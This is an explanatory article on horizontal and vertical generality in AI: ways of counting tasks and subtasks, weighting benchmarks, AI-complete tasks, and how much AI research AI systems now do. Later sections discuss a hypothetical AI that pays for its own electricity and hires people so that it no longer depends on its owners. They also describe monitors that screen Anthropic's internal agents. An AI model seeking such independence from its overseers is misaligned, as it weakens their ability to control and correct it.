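# Horizontal and Vertical Generality in AI Systems

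## Two meanings of generality

Horizontal and vertical generality are two ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system can be general. A system has horizontal generality when it can contribute to many different kinds of tasks. It has vertical generality when it can take a given task from start to finish, efficiently and with little outside help. A system may have a lot of one and hardly any of the other. A chatbot that drafts letters, explains tax rules and repairs spreadsheet formulas is useful for many kinds of work, but someone usually has to give it the facts, check the result and send it off. A driverless taxi does only one job, but it does nearly all of that job itself.

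People debating AI often conflate horizontal and vertical generality because the word "general" covers both. It appears in "general-purpose AI", a category in European Union law, and in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do whatever cognitive work a human can do. A manager is asking about horizontal generality when she wonders how many of her staff might find a use for a system, and about vertical generality when she wonders whether she can leave a whole job to it unsupervised. The answer to one question may be a poor guide to the other.

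The terms come from *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a note of a few paragraphs that the pseudonymous writer tailcalled posted on 29 April 2023 to LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of reasoning and AI. The note proposes definitions and offers no data. It drew only a handful of comments, and most of the research relevant to the distinction uses other terms.

The note deliberately defines intelligence broadly, as "the ability to process information and make decisions", which includes most ordinary computer programs as well as people. General ability is intelligence that applies to many different tasks. Within general ability, tailcalled defines horizontal generality as "the ability to contribute to many different tasks" and vertical generality as "the ability to efficiently complete tasks with minimal outside assistance".

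The note gives calculators and search engines as examples of horizontal generality. An accountant, a bridge engineer and a shopper can all use a calculator, but it does only a small part of what each is trying to do. A person still has to work out which numbers matter, enter them and decide what to do about the answer. The note's examples of vertical generality are animals and plants. A wild plant survives and reproduces without a gardener's help, growing towards the light and timing its flowering by the length of the day. Under the note's broad definition of intelligence, this counts as processing information and making decisions. In spring 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, tailcalled suggested that humans were arguably on the frontier of both dimensions.

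Describing a plant as having generality is puzzling if general ability means intelligence that applies to many tasks, because a plant has only one. The term makes the most sense if it refers to the many different pieces of work within a single task, all of which a system must be able to do to complete the task alone. For example, *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a large organisation that delivers one very specific thing still has to do its own accounting, sales and human resource management. The paper counts only the tasks that external users can ask a system to perform, so on its definition such an organisation is specialised. In tailcalled's terms, the organisation has little horizontal generality but a great deal of vertical generality, because the variety is within the task. A proposal in the comments under the note, to measure vertical generality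 by the share of a task's cognitive subtasks that a system can do, rests on the same idea.

### Tasks and fields of knowledge

Horizontal and vertical generality describe tasks, which are the outputs of work. tailcalled expects most readers to be tempted to equate them with breadth and depth of knowledge, as in the difference between a generalist and a specialist, but rejects this reading. Breadth and depth of knowledge describe fields of information, which is an input to work.

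Depth in one field does not guarantee vertical generality. Software development, for example, requires an understanding of what users need as well as skill in programming. If a system that knew everything about programming languages and nothing about people were asked for a booking system for a dental practice, it might well write flawless code for the wrong product, because it would not know that receptionists move appointments around all day. It would need outside help to supply that knowledge. Conversely, skill in a single field, such as mathematics or conflict resolution, improves performance on many tasks, so a system can have horizontal generality without broad knowledge. A calculator is an extreme case, since it does only arithmetic but is useful in almost every line of work.

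The examples show that neither pair of concepts implies the other. The pairs still seem likely to go together most of the time, since a system that knows many fields will tend to be somewhat useful in many tasks. But the software example nearly reverses the familiar translation, because the brilliant programmer that cannot finish the job alone lacks breadth. Long and varied tasks probably require knowledge of several fields more often than extreme depth in one.

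The distinction between inputs and outputs is also less clear than the argument requires. Conflict resolution appears in the note as a field of knowledge, but mediators do it for a living, so it would be a task on a list of occupations. The distinction is still usable because someone has to write the list of tasks first. Whatever a system then draws on to complete a task on that list is an input, at least for that task.

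Another problem with "breadth" and "depth" is that some researchers use them to describe agents rather than knowledge. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test) for AI agents that operate computers, uses "depth" for how far an agent can work without human intervention. This is close to vertical generality but is a weak indicator of how much the agent knows.

### Other uses of the same words

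One commenter under the note had already used "horizontal generality" and "vertical generality" with different meanings. Horizontal generality is the commenter's term for the ability to apply what one learned from solving one problem to others with a similar structure, as when someone notices that finding the best delivery route is a problem in graph theory, the mathematics of points and the links between them. Vertical generality is the ability to use one's knowledge to increase one's intelligence, by making tools or designing smarter agents that share one's aims. The commenter's example is a person who can't solve problems in quantum mechanics and so learns to build a superintelligence to solve them.

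These ideas are worthwhile, but they concern how a system acquires its abilities, whereas tailcalled's terms concern what the system can do once it has them. The note's examples show the difference. A calculator doesn't learn or transfer anything from one problem to another, so it has no horizontal generality in the commenter's sense. A plant doesn't design smarter agents, so it has no vertical generality in that sense either. Still, transfer between similar problems may be one of the main reasons a learning system can help with many tasks, which is horizontal generality in tailcalled's sense.

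The software business has a third usage, probably the one most people will meet first, in which a "vertical" is an industry. The newsletter essay *Horizontal vs. vertical AI* describes a vertical software product as one that serves the needs of an industry, such as Toast's point-of-sale software for restaurants or Glofox's software for fitness clubs. A horizontal product targets one use case across many industries. A buyer can learn little from either label about generality as tailcalled defines it. Restaurant payment software is vertical in the business sense, but it does only a small part of running a restaurant. A program that transcribes meetings for banks, hospitals and other industries is horizontal in the business sense, but transcription may be the only kind of task it performs.

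Vertical generality is also close in meaning to "autonomy". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They understand autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which usually comes from people but can also come from another AI system. Needing no direction overlaps a good deal with needing no help, but a system can have one without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner starts on its own schedule and runs without anyone steering it, but someone still has to pull it out from under the sofa and empty its bin. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "generality" for the range of tasks and contexts an agent can handle, which is horizontal generality. No single one of their four dimensions corresponds to vertical generality.

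### General at what, how well and at what cost

Whether a system is general, in either sense, depends on the list of tasks, the quality of work that counts as success, and the resources the system may use, so nobody can settle the question by inspecting the system alone.

The list of use cases matters most, and it is hard to decide what to write on it. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* imagines a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that translates messages on a social media platform. The use case could be "social media", "translation", or "next-token prediction", since the model works by predicting the next word or fragment of a word. The last description makes the model appear to do only one thing. The choice of description can also raise the count. A single model that handles a hundred languages covers one item on a list that has one line for translation,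 but 9,900 items on a list that has a line for each ordered pair of languages.

Vertical generality also depends on task granularity, which is how finely the list divides the work. If the item is "run a social media platform", the translation model does a tiny part of it and has very little vertical generality on that task. If the item is "translate this message", the model may do all of it. When a large task is divided into small ones, a system that could not finish the large task can finish many of the small ones but not others, so its lack of vertical generality is now measured as a lack of horizontal generality.

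A system that has mastered fifty board games can do more tasks than one that plays a single game, writes passable verse and checks proofs, but few people would call it more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel account for this by considering the diversity of tasks as well as their number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, describes the five levels of generality they propose in place of a simple division into narrow and general systems. At the second level, an agent has mastered a set of closely related tasks that share a structure and a type of objective, such as board games. At the third, it works across domains that require different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. At the fourth, it can handle most human cognitive domains.

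Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale counts the tasks an agent has mastered, while tailcalled's definition counts the tasks to which a system can contribute. The calculator, tailcalled's model case of horizontal generality, would score badly on a scale of mastery because it contributes to many tasks but masters hardly anything beyond arithmetic. A count of mastered tasks mixes the two kinds of generality, since a system gets credit for a task only if it can contribute to it (horizontal) and do enough of it to finish (vertical). Many tests of AI systems count in this way, so a rising score does not show which of the two has improved.

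Someone also has to decide whose tasks go on the list. One tradition draws them from the human economy. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote in 2005 that systems with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks people are paid to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the common practice of using human intelligence as the model of generality, and suggests that it may come partly from "the urge for self-flattery". This objection bears on the claim that humans are at the frontier of both dimensions, because humans wrote the list of tasks on which they do well. The best-known attempt to avoid a human list is by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version covers every environment that a computer could in principle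 simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. According to the 2026 paper, they used the term "universal intelligence" because they thought human intelligence was far too limited a standard.

A performance threshold is the quality that work must reach before a task counts as done. A rough translation is enough for a tourist reading a menu but useless to a court interpreting a contract, so whether a model passes depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of tasks a system can be said to do. It also lowers vertical generality, because the system needed help with any step that a person has to redo. The word "contribute" also needs a threshold, though a lower one, and tailcalled does not say how small a contribution can be and still count. Without a minimum, an information-processing tool that helped only slightly with many tasks would have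 very high horizontal generality.

The last of the three is the resource budget: the time, money, computing power and number of attempts that a system may use. The word "efficiently" in the definition of vertical generality implies some such limit. A program that checks every possible continuation to the end of a game could, with unlimited time, play both noughts and crosses and chess perfectly. It would finish its calculations for noughts and crosses in an instant but not those for chess in the lifetime of the universe, so whether it can play both games depends on how much time the evaluator allows. A comment under *Horizontal vs vertical generality* treats cost-efficiency as separate from both kinds of generality, and suggests that an AI able to improve itself might raise it alongside them or instead of them. Keeping it separate seems cleaner, since otherwise every system would gain vertical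 generality whenever electricity became cheaper. Even so, an evaluator has to fix some budget before calling a task complete. Legg and Hutter's formal definition sets none, so it would give the exhaustive game-player full marks for chess.

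## A calculator, a cat and a skyscraper: counting tasks and subtasks

In the comments under *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a reader asked tailcalled for versions of the two definitions precise enough to make predictions with. tailcalled replied that a system's horizontal generality could be measured by counting how many tasks on a big list it can contribute to. The first three tasks on the list are to invent and deploy a profitable new AI system, to build a skyscraper, and to "form a cat" that catches and eats mice, mates and raises kittens. On these three tasks, a cat scores 1, a calculator scores 2, and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, scores 3. The calculator presumably contributes to the first two tasks because entrepreneurs and engineers need arithmetic, but not to the third because cats don't use it.

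tailcalled measures vertical generality within one task at a time. Anyone building a skyscraper has to acquire land, get permits, dig, pour concrete and so on, and each of these subtasks takes some physical work and some thinking. tailcalled leaves out the physical work because the measure is about intelligence, but adds that it may matter to someone rating robots. The remaining work is a set of cognitive subtasks. A system's vertical generality on the task is the fraction of them that it can perform. An AI without a body could therefore get full marks for the skyscraper if it could make every decision that construction requires.

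To write this as formulas, let K(t) be the set of cognitive subtasks that task t requires. For a system s:

V(s, t) = (number of subtasks in K(t) that s can do) ÷ (number of subtasks in K(t))

H(s) = number of tasks t on the list for which V(s, t) is greater than 0

In the formula for H, "contribute" has its simplest sense, which is doing at least one required subtask. A system has one H for the whole list but a separate V for each task, so its vertical generality is a row of numbers until someone decides how to combine them. tailcalled gives no figures for the calculator, so suppose that arithmetic makes up 5% of the cognitive subtasks in launching an AI product and 10% of those in building a skyscraper. The calculator's row would be 0.05, 0.10, 0, and the cat's is 0, 0, 1.

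### Contributing and completing

Now suppose only completed tasks count, meaning those for which V equals 1. The calculator's count falls from 2 to 0, because it can't launch a company or put up a building. The cat's count stays at 1 and the superintelligence's at 3. The calculator now ranks below the cat instead of above it, though their abilities haven't changed.

An evaluator can also set the threshold, the smallest contribution that counts, between these extremes. With the invented figures above, the calculator scores 2 if the threshold is 5% of a task, 1 if it is 10%, and 0 if it is higher. The cat scores 1 at all of these thresholds.

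Counting every contribution is too generous for most purposes. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, compared ways of distinguishing general-purpose systems from fixed-purpose ones. One way is to count the distinct tasks a system could in principle perform. They objected that a rudimentary autocomplete program could in principle write the rest of a complex report, but would do it poorly. They also thought the draft law's wording might cover linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data.

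Counting only completed tasks has the opposite fault. A search engine that saved every researcher in the world an hour a day would score 0.

Some published scores combine partial credit with pass-or-fail scoring. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers through the screen, averages results from four benchmarks. It keeps fractional scores for partly completed tasks on OSWorld and WAA, but scores tasks on macOSWorld and ScienceBoard as pass or fail. An agent that did half of every task, and earned half marks wherever they were available, would score 50, 50, 0 and 0, for an average of 25. An agent that completed a quarter of the tasks on each benchmark and made no progress on the rest would also score 25, but it would be far more useful to someone who wanted to delegate a whole task.

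The cat's perfect score is also somewhat suspect, because tailcalled defined the task as being a cat. If the list included "be a calculator", meaning to accept key presses and display the right answer, the calculator would complete a task as well. Being a cat requires more, since a cat has to find prey, judge leaps, avoid dogs and move its kittens when the nest stops being safe, all on its own. But V is a fraction, so a system that does the only subtask of a small task scores 1, just like a system that does all thousand subtasks of a large one. V doesn't measure the size of the task, and whoever writes the list decides how large each task is.

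### One project or ten

The way an evaluator counts tasks can determine whether a gap in a system's abilities lowers its vertical or horizontal generality. For example, a system might be able to do nine of a project's ten equal subtasks. If the evaluator lists the project as one task, the system contributes to one task out of one, and its vertical generality is 0.9. If the evaluator lists each subtask as a separate task, the system contributes to nine tasks out of ten, and its vertical generality is 1 on each of the nine.

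Average coverage, the mean of V over every task on the list, is 0.9 both times. It includes a zero for each task to which the system contributes nothing. Those zeros add nothing to the sum, so for a system that contributes to m tasks out of n:

average coverage = (m ÷ n) × (mean V on the m tasks)

For the single large task this is 1 × 0.9, and for the ten small ones it is 0.9 × 1. The evaluator could also divide the project into two or five equal tasks:

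| Tasks on the list | Contributed to | Mean V on those | Completed | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.9 | 0 of 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |

The share of completed tasks changes most, from none to 90%, so a critic and the system's developer could use different lists and truthfully report very different results. The share of tasks to which the system contributes stays at 100% until the missing subtask is listed separately. On the longest list, contributing to a task is the same as completing it, because the subtasks aren't divided any further.

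Two task lists of the same length can also give different results. Suppose an evaluator groups the ten subtasks into five pairs, and the system can do only eight of the ten. If the two missing subtasks are in the same pair, the system contributes to four of the five tasks and completes all four. If they are in different pairs, it contributes to all five tasks, completing three and doing half of each of the other two. Average coverage is 0.8 in both cases.

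The arithmetic shows that whether a model counts as "broad but shallow" depends partly on how someone has divided up the work. The distinction can still be meaningful, because systems that face the same list can differ. Suppose there are two projects of ten subtasks each. One system can do five subtasks in each project, and another can do all ten in one project and none in the other. Both have average coverage of 0.5, but only the second can finish a project. If the evaluator listed the twenty subtasks separately, each system would get ten out of twenty, and the difference would disappear because the list wouldn't show which subtasks belong together. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) makes the same complaint about averages in general, because a system that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same mean score as one that fails only on the hardest.

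The derivation also assumes that a project is no more than the sum of its parts, which is seldom true. Someone has to identify the ten steps, put them in order and pass the results of one to the next. An evaluator who lists the steps separately has already done that work for the system. Suppose planning counts as an eleventh subtask of the undivided project and the system can't plan. Its vertical generality is then 9 out of 11, or about 0.82, though it still does nine of the ten steps on the longer list. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) sets out axioms for general intelligence and treats compositionality (roughly, the ability to handle tasks built out of other tasks) as a separate requirement from breadth.

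It is also hard to identify everything in K(t). *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", along with workplace studies which consistently find that workers do things their task descriptions leave out. A list of the subtasks in building a skyscraper will probably omit what an experienced site manager does but cannot explain. Steps that are hard to describe also tend to be hard to automate, so the omissions will usually make a system's vertical generality look too high.

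### Weighting the tasks

Average coverage stayed at 0.9 only because every task on a given list was the same size. If the evaluator splits the project into one task with the nine subtasks the system can do and another with the one it can't, V is 1 and 0, and the plain average drops to 0.5. The obvious remedy is to weight the tasks:

weighted coverage = sum over all tasks of w(t) × V(s, t), where the weights w(t) add up to 1

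With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, coverage is 0.9 again. Dhar and colleagues define generality in much the same way, as a model's expected performance over a "task environment" in which each task has a probability that acts as its weight.

Time is a convenient weight because the hours for the steps add up to the hours for the whole project, however the evaluator divides it. If a project takes a skilled person a hundred hours, for example, it could be split into ten steps of ten hours each. If the evaluator weights by frequency instead, splitting the project into ten steps multiplies its weight by ten, because each step is as frequent as the whole project. A firm that builds four towers a year also digs four sets of foundations and applies for four sets of permits. To avoid this inflation, the evaluator would also have to account for how long each step takes.

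But the hours a task takes depend on the tools people already have. When offices employed rooms of clerks to do arithmetic, a pocket calculator would have covered a good share of the working day. The same sums now take seconds because everyone has a calculator, so if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them today, a calculator covers almost nothing.

Weighting tasks by money gives stranger results. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* describes a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as general if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. The paper likens this to counting use cases and weighting each by its financial value. By that standard, it says, the investment firm BlackRock's trading system Aladdin, and probably Google's advertising algorithms, would be much more general than language models. *A Definition of AGI* (2025)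 also rejects economic value as a test, noting that the iPhone earns billions but is a narrow technology. Financial value is also harder to add up than time, because a skyscraper that is nine-tenths built is not worth nine-tenths of its finished price.

Weights that add up can prevent an evaluator from changing a system's total coverage by redrawing the task list, but not from moving that coverage between the two dimensions. For example, if the ten-step project is weighted by hours and counted as one task, it still gives full horizontal reach and a V of 0.9. If it is counted as ten tasks, it gives a reach of 0.9 and a V of 1.

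Giving every domain equal weight is also a choice. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark of agents on commercial work, gives each of its six occupational domains a sixth of the overall score. Human resources has 11 tasks and procurement and operations has 23, so a single human resources task counts for about twice as much as a procurement task. *AlphaEval* argues that an agent ready for real use needs competence in every domain, which is a sensible reason to reward horizontal generality. But the problem of granularity then applies to domains as well as tasks. If the designers merged these two domains into one, their combined weight would fall from a third of the total to a fifth.

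Weights can also come from the scoring formula. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which coding agents try to make software run faster. Its official score is a harmonic mean, which uses the sum of the reciprocals of the task scores, so a score close to zero adds a very large term. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight, depending on the submission. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a score of 0.00134 carried 33.6%. The paper accepts that punishing failures is reasonable, but a reader who sees 498 tasks will probably assume the score describes performance across all of them.

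Duplicates also distort a list. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warned that when several tasks cover the same aspect of performance, the average is biased towards that aspect. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) propose that similar tasks share their weight. If a list has one task about launching an AI product and twenty about building nearly identical skyscrapers, skyscrapers make up 95% of the score under equal weights. Under the proposed weights, the twenty would together count for roughly as much as one skyscraper, or about half the total. The benchmark's designer has to supply a measure of how similar any two tasks are. The method also doesn't correct for splitting one project into several tasks. Applying for permits and pouring concrete are parts of the same project, but they are so different that as separate tasks they would share little or no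 weight.

Tasks in real benchmarks seem to overlap a lot. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared the scores of 16 AI systems using principal component analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying patterns in a large table of numbers. On HumanEvalFix, which has 164 tasks, one pattern accounted for 86.2% of the variation in scores, and two accounted for 90%. On FinanceAgent, which has 50 tasks, it took six patterns to reach 90%. Solving all 164 tasks in HumanEvalFix would therefore be weak evidence that a system can do 164 different kinds of things. These results depend on which systems are tested, because similar systems tend to find the same tasks difficult. A more varied group might reveal differences between tasks that these 16 did not.

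### Official lists and natural units

Fixing the list in advance at least prevents anyone from dividing the work to suit the result. Uuk and colleagues considered several legal tests of generality, including one that would classify a system as general-purpose if it could foreseeably do a broad range of tasks, ten for example, from an official EU list. O\*NET, the United States government's database of occupations, has about 19,500 task statements and a list of 300 broader work activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O\*NET's longer list counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as distinct tasks, so if the EU adopted its wording, a chatbot that only advised finance ministers on economic policy would count as doing two of the ten tasks. Uuk and colleagues also point out that developers might exploit a numerical threshold to avoid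 regulation, and that officials would have to keep adding tasks as new technologies created them.

People usually agree on whether two tasks are different. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies how the number of training tasks affects AI agents, needed a rule for what counts as one task. Its default rule discards any task whose description is too similar to another's, as measured by a language model, but a strict setting of that rule removed tasks that were distinct. The paper also tried counting tasks by the sequence of tools a correct solution uses, and by the structure of the program that checks the answer. Three people judged whether the tasks in each of 500 pairs required materially different skills or uses of tools. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough for many purposes,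 but a legal threshold based on such judgments would leave many cases open to dispute.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that a precise list of the tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose is "not feasible". As a rough criterion, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. But a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only transcribe speech meets this criterion and still isn't general-purpose, because it performs a narrow set of tasks. The Commission therefore still relies on an informal count of distinct tasks in difficult cases.

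Informal counts of tasks can also differ. The Commission gives modelling weather patterns or physical systems as an example of a narrow set of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts an AI as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of sufficiently distinct tasks within a single domain, such as structural biology. A model that forecast frost for farmers, storm tracks for shipping companies and wind for power stations could be narrow by the Commission's example and general-purpose by the report's definition. People who agreed on what the model can do could still classify it differently because they divided its work into tasks more or less finely.

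A fixed list also encourages developers to prepare for that list. Dhar and colleagues imagine an engineer who assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, and builds a robot that excels at both but fails at polo. Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as generally intelligent. That result is about a yes-or-no property, so it is less of a problem for the measures discussed here. If the pass mark is 90% and a system scores exactly 90%, any shift of weight towards the tasks it fails will disqualify it. Average coverage is steadier because V always lies between 0 and 1, so moving 1% of the weight from some tasks to others can change the average by at most 0.01.

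A more promising fix is to use natural units, pieces of work that people already have some reason to treat as wholes. A contract is a good example because the client's decision to accept or reject the result settles where the task ends and how good the work has to be. *AutoTailor* (2026) applies a similar idea to small tasks on websites. Each unit should be a single, meaningful and self-contained task for the user, which excludes both merely opening a page and carrying out a string of loosely related steps.

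Natural units still depend on how people organise work. A developer may contract out the structural engineering for one tower and use its own engineers for the next, which turns a separate contract into an internal step. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* reviews economic explanations for why companies bring work in-house, including transaction costs and the difficulty of specifying a contract, and none of them concerns how many cognitive abilities the work requires. Occupations have a similar weakness, because they are partly bundles of work that one person can learn and fit into a week, and a machine may not have those limits. Even so, natural units are probably the best basis for measuring vertical generality, because someone outside the evaluation wants the whole thing done.

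*A Definition of AGI* tests separate abilities instead of tasks. It describes its weights as "one of many possible configurations" and recommends publishing a system's full profile alongside the total. Publishing the full results would also help with a list of tasks. Readers could then use the V for each task to apply their own threshold and weights. To redefine the tasks, they would also need to know which subtasks the system had completed and which tasks those belonged to.

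### AI-complete tasks

As an evaluator merges tasks into larger ones, each task tends to require a wider range of abilities. The extreme case is a task that requires nearly all of them. Computer scientists call such tasks "AI-complete", a term Fanya Montalvo coined by analogy with NP-complete problems, which are so closely related that a fast method for solving any one of them would yield a fast method for all the others.

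The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, calls a problem *AI-complete* if solving it presupposes building a human-level intelligence. Its examples are building a system that sees as well as a human and one that understands and speaks a language as well as a human. The entry says these problems "may appear to be modular", but that every attempt up to 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problems seemed to require. Language might not be a separate module, because almost any cognitive task can come up in conversation. A system that could handle any conversation as well as people can would have to be able to explain a tax rule, spot the flaw in a proof and tell when a friend was joking.

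Suppose that K(t) contains every subtask required by any other task on the list. A system with a V of 1 on t then has a V of 1 on every other task, so complete vertical generality on t implies complete horizontal generality. This holds only when V is 1. A system with a V of 0.9 on an AI-complete task could be missing any tenth of human ability, and what else it could do would depend on which tenth was missing. Contributing to an AI-complete task is even weaker evidence of generality, because a calculator can contribute to one.

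In practice it is hard to know which tasks are AI-complete. Researchers once put machine translation in this category, and language models now translate well. Perhaps translation never required human-level intelligence, or perhaps users settled for a lower performance threshold. The best AI translators today are broad systems that also write code and answer legal questions, as one would expect if translation were AI-complete. But programs that could only translate were already good enough for menus and emails, so translating everyday text, at least, required less general ability than it had seemed to.

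## AI that does AI research or runs a shop: what counts as outside help

How vertically general a system is depends on what counts as outside help. A reader commenting on *Horizontal vs vertical generality* raised this problem with the example of an AI that can do everything OpenAI's research and development group does, and so can improve its own software without direct human intervention. The reader called this AI vertically general, because it could do all the work that AI research requires, but not horizontally general, because it might be unable to drive a car, eat with a spoon, hold a conversation in real time or watch a video.

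The claim about horizontal generality is doubtful. An AI that could replace OpenAI's researchers could write software, analyse data, plan projects and explain its results, so it could contribute to most office work. The reader's exceptions mostly involve physical work and speed. tailcalled's measure leaves out physical work and gives credit for partial contributions, so an AI that can't drive could still earn credit by planning the route. AI research may also be close to AI-complete, in which case an AI that could do all of it could do most other cognitive tasks too.

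### Electricity for an AI, air for a cat

In the exchange that followed, about vertical generality, another participant replied that an AI needs electricity and hardware. If its creators supply the electricity and have to keep choosing to maintain the hardware, then the AI can't do these necessary subtasks of AI research. The participant contrasted an AI that someone must own with one that could negotiate contracts, earn an income, buy its own electricity and hire people to look after its machines.

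The reader answered that a cat counts as vertically general even though it doesn't create the food, water and air it needs. Electricity could likewise be part of an AI's environment. The reader admitted that the line between environment and outside help was somewhat arbitrary. Electricity seemed as generic as air. Hardware was more debatable, though the ability to rent computers over the internet through cloud computing made it nearly generic too.

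The respondent then pointed out that a cat takes its food from surroundings that are roughly in equilibrium, while a company's AI is part of a larger entity that wins resources from the surroundings and passes them on to it. The reader accepted this but preferred to speak of an "uncaring" environment, and adjusted the example to fit. In the new version, the AI starts with seed capital, sells access to its improved versions, and uses the proceeds to pay for its electricity and computing. Nobody then has to give it special treatment, and it seems to have as much vertical generality as an animal or plant. The respondent found that reasonable.

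The agreed test works well for resources. An evaluator asks whether the supplier would provide the same thing to anyone else on the same terms. Electricity at the standard tariff passes, and free computing from a parent company fails. A feral cat passes, but a house cat fails because its owner has taken over the subtask of finding food. The test has to apply to a period rather than a whole life, since every kitten starts on its mother's milk and an AI's seed capital is the equivalent.

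The test works less well for labour, because an AI can buy human judgment as well as electricity. An AI could pay its way by hiring people to do all its research, and they might treat it like any other employer, but hiring would be the only subtask it did itself. An ordinary vending machine can also take in enough money to cover its stock and unsubsidised electricity, yet a person makes every decision in the business except whether the coins are genuine. So an evaluator has to ask who does each cognitive subtask as well as who pays for it.

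An AI can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to its ability. For example, it generally can't open a bank account in its own name, so a person has to provide one, which is help that human entrepreneurs don't need.

The test is also stricter than the standard people apply to each other. A salaried researcher gets her desk, computer and electricity from an employer, the kind of larger entity the respondent had in mind, but nobody counts these as help with her paper. A fairer rule would count as part of the environment whatever a competent person would normally receive for the same task. Electricity and hardware would then be part of the environment if the task is to do research in a laboratory, but outside help if it is to run a self-supporting AI company. Advice is still a grey area, since human researchers also get it from colleagues, but if a colleague has to redo the analysis, that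 is outside help in either task.

The task therefore has to be defined before the boundary, because "improve itself" could mean almost anything. The blog post *Experiments with automated ML experiments* (2025) gives two extremes. At one, GPT-4 could write a short piece of code for a new optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts a model, and someone might conceivably have used that code to speed up GPT-4.5. At the other, an AI that improved itself without any help would make its own chips out of common minerals. The post's target, which people can evaluate now, is the work of a human machine-learning researcher or engineer. That work consists of writing better code for language models, preparing the data and managing the training.

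### How much AI research do AI systems do?

Some AI companies now publish estimates of how much of this work their own systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an R&D automation index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

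By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above. None of it was at AL5, where the AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

The 26% index resembles the counts of tasks in the previous section and does not measure Claude's vertical generality on AI research. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* quotes Anthropic's definition, which is that Claude can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt". Although "end-to-end" suggests the whole task, "most" allows part of it to be left to others, so the threshold lies somewhere between contributing to a task and completing it. If "most" means more than half, the work that Claude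 leads adds at least 0.13 (0.26 × 0.5) to weighted coverage, and the work on which it collaborates would add an unknown amount. If the threshold were complete autonomy, the index would be zero.

A threshold also makes progress look more abrupt than it is. If Claude's share of a task rises from 45% to 55%, the task may move from "collaborates" to "leads", and it then adds as much to the index as a task on which Claude's share rose from 0% to 95%. Some of the jump since February could therefore come from modest improvements on many tasks already near the threshold. The levels also differ in how closely people direct the work, so a task could move up because researchers had stopped checking each step, even if Claude's share was the same.

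Only some kinds of human supervision count as outside help. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system analyses the agents' activity afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people. These monitors reduce the agents' autonomy by restricting what they may do, but they don't do any of the research. A researcher who tells an agent that its experiment can't answer the question contributes to the research, but the monitoring figures don't show how often that happens.

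Outsiders can't easily check the index. Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. Its earlier claims about automation have also been disputed. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. An index based on work records avoids some of those weaknesses.

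METR has since made its own assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research in October 2026. Globaia's summary describes the result as a subjective estimate for a single laboratory. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment much more than is ideal.

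OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more direct evidence about human help. It announces that OpenAI has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which the company defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So the intern starts work after someone has chosen the problem and defined it well.

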